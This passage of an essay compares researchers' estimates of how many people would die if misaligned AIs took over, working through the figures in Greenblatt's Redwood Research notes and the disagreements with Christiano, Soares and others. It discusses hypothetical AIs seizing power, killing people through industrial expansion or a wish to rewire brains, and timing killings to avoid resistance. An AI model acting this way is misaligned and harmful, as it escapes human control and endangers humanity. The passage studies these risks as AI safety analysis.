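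This is a good answer to the claim that killing everyone would be too difficult, but it does not explain why an AI would want to. In the same example, most Dutch people survived the occupation, but the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The Nazis had power over both groups, and their aims determined which group mostly survived.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people will die, on average over all the ways a takeover might go, and that there is about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Because the first figure is an average, it is not a prediction that half of humanity would die. For example, an even chance that everyone or no one would die also gives 50%.

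He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because it expected something in return. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs or never got round to acting on it. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore

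0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning more than a thousandth. Allowing for this lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, and the product rises to 72%. Some AIs might not want fast industrial growth at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

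His next cause of death is an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent. Because people feature so heavily in its training, an AI might acquire wants specifically about them. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brains to approve of it, which Greenblatt counts as killing them. Such an AI need not hate anyone, and might even act out of a kind of fondness. The last cause is the takeover itself, which he thinks could kill most people or almost no one.

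| Cause of death | Chance that a high fraction die | Chance of extinction | Share of people killed, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not kill everyone | not given | 5% | 25% |

Greenblatt's 25% is slightly high, but his guesses are too rough for the difference to matter. The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industry does not kill everyone, so it adds about 4 percentage points. Together the causes give a 19% to 23% chance of extinction, depending on how much the active wish to kill overlaps with the others.

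He then estimates that about 35% of people would die in expectation in the cases without extinction, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 35% can also be checked against his other figures, which imply that, without extinction, industry kills about 16% of people and the takeover about 21%. If an active wish to kill adds another 3%, and the causes are independent, the combined figure is 36%.

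His numbers also show that some motives are more likely than others to leave survivors. When industry kills a high fraction of people, it kills everyone in three cases out of five. The takeover itself causes nearly as many expected deaths, but only a fifth of them come from cases in which everyone dies.

### Where other estimates differ

Christiano's figure is close to Greenblatt's. Replying to Soares, he wrote that the chance of a takeover killing billions was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Soon afterwards he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, which again implies a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He gave no separate figure for extinction. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing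 control of AI in the very near term and said that "most people could die". This warning about takeover was more urgent, but it did not revise his estimate of how many people would die in one.

The largest disagreement is over Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. A commenter under his notes at Redwood Research would go no higher than 10 to 15%. The commenter put only 1% on care that came from training, and most of the rest on trade with aliens. Using 10 to 15% in Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people from about 25% to about 90%. Christiano said he could see the chance of an AI caring a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

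Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. In a later comment under the Redwood Research notes, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions hold and the two motivations are independent, the chance of at least one being sufficient is 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But he agreed that the two are correlated, and the conditions on trade might not hold, so the chance should be lower. He now gave a 35% chance that industry would kill most people and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

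People also disagree about how many would die during the takeover itself. One commenter thought that nearly any misaligned AI that lacked total dominance would benefit from killing all or almost all of humanity. Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for coup leaders. Others objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and that governments that commit mass murder face sanctions, whereas an AI might not need subjects or trade.

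The objection weakens the comparison, but Greenblatt has a better argument. In the AI 2027 scenario, killing people early would have risked a stronger response, while the AI could safely gain power by waiting. Killing them at the end hardly affected its chance of success. He also asks how much more an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. Anyone who argues that an AI would kill everyone while taking power has to show that it would gain from the last deaths as well as the first.

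The reader who expected people to fight back put expected deaths after a takeover much higher, at about 89% of humanity. That reader thought it unlikely that an AI would be just powerful and hostile enough to kill about half of humanity, and compared this to plane crashes, in which either most passengers survive or most die. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people are spread across a planet rather than sitting in one cabin. The reader's overall estimates were a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, 8% that between 1% and 99% of people die, and 63% that fewer than 1% die. If half die on average in the middle group, expected deaths are 33 out of 37, or 89%. But this leaves out every takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to about 70%.

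Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. Their confidence depends on their view that an AI would almost certainly not care about people in a way that kept them alive. Their estimate also differs from Greenblatt's partly because Soares counts replacement by a facsimile as death, while Greenblatt doesn't count an upload that the person would accept. Greenblatt doesn't think this definition affects his own numbers much, because an AI willing to run uploads would have to give up only a little more to keep people physically alive.

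News reports usually give the overall chance of extinction rather than the chance if AI takes over. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. People can reach the same overall figure while disagreeing about how likely a takeover is and how likely it would be to kill everyone. If takeover were the only route to extinction, someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover would reach 10% by thinking a takeover 40% likely. Someone certain that a takeover would kill everyone would reach it by thinking a takeover only 10% likely.

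All these numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover or measured how much a future AI would care about people. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and when the forum hosting them chose to feature them, he regretted that nobody had written anything better. In his comment under Soares's post, he first put the chance of an AI killing more than 99% of people at 50%, then later lowered it to 20%. His notes give a 25% chance that everyone dies, which should be the less likely outcome. Differences in what he counts as death may explain some of this, but a gap of five percentage points between two such estimates means very little.

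### Whether "everyone dies" is a misleading warning

The commenter who objected to Soares's wording thought it was especially important to check the claim because of the motive Soares might have for making it. Soares cares most about what becomes of the wider universe, but telling people that they will almost certainly die would win their support for his cause whether or not it was true. Similarly, the commenter argued, a climate activist shouldn't say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone, even if missing it would be very bad.

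Soares denied he was misleading anyone. He said every plausible future he could see for humanity after a takeover involved something he would plainly call death. He also thought people who claim to care only about their own families would change their minds on reflection. As for exotic possibilities such as aliens reviving the dead, he pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife don't mention it when they warn friends about lethal dangers.

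That is a fair defence of his honesty, because he was stating what he believed. But listeners can still get a false idea of what other researchers believe. One commenter under his post had assumed that practically everyone who worried about AI put the chance of extinction after a takeover above 90%, and was surprised to learn otherwise. Greenblatt's notes caused milder confusion. A reader had to reread them to check whether the 25% chance of extinction assumed a takeover, and Greenblatt added that condition to his conclusion.

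Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact number should matter little in deciding how seriously to take the danger. Christiano wrote that the probability of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. Greenblatt hoped that nobody's concern about AI depended on everyone dying, since a takeover would be terrible in any case. A commenter on his notes suspected that many people, especially religious ones, would rather die than survive by having an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo.

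But if extinction is not needed to justify the warning, there is little reason to present it as certain. Hubinger told the public that AI "could kill all humans", which is consistent with every estimate above. To say that a takeover would kill everyone, one must be nearly certain that the AI would not care about people even slightly, and researchers disagree about that premise most.
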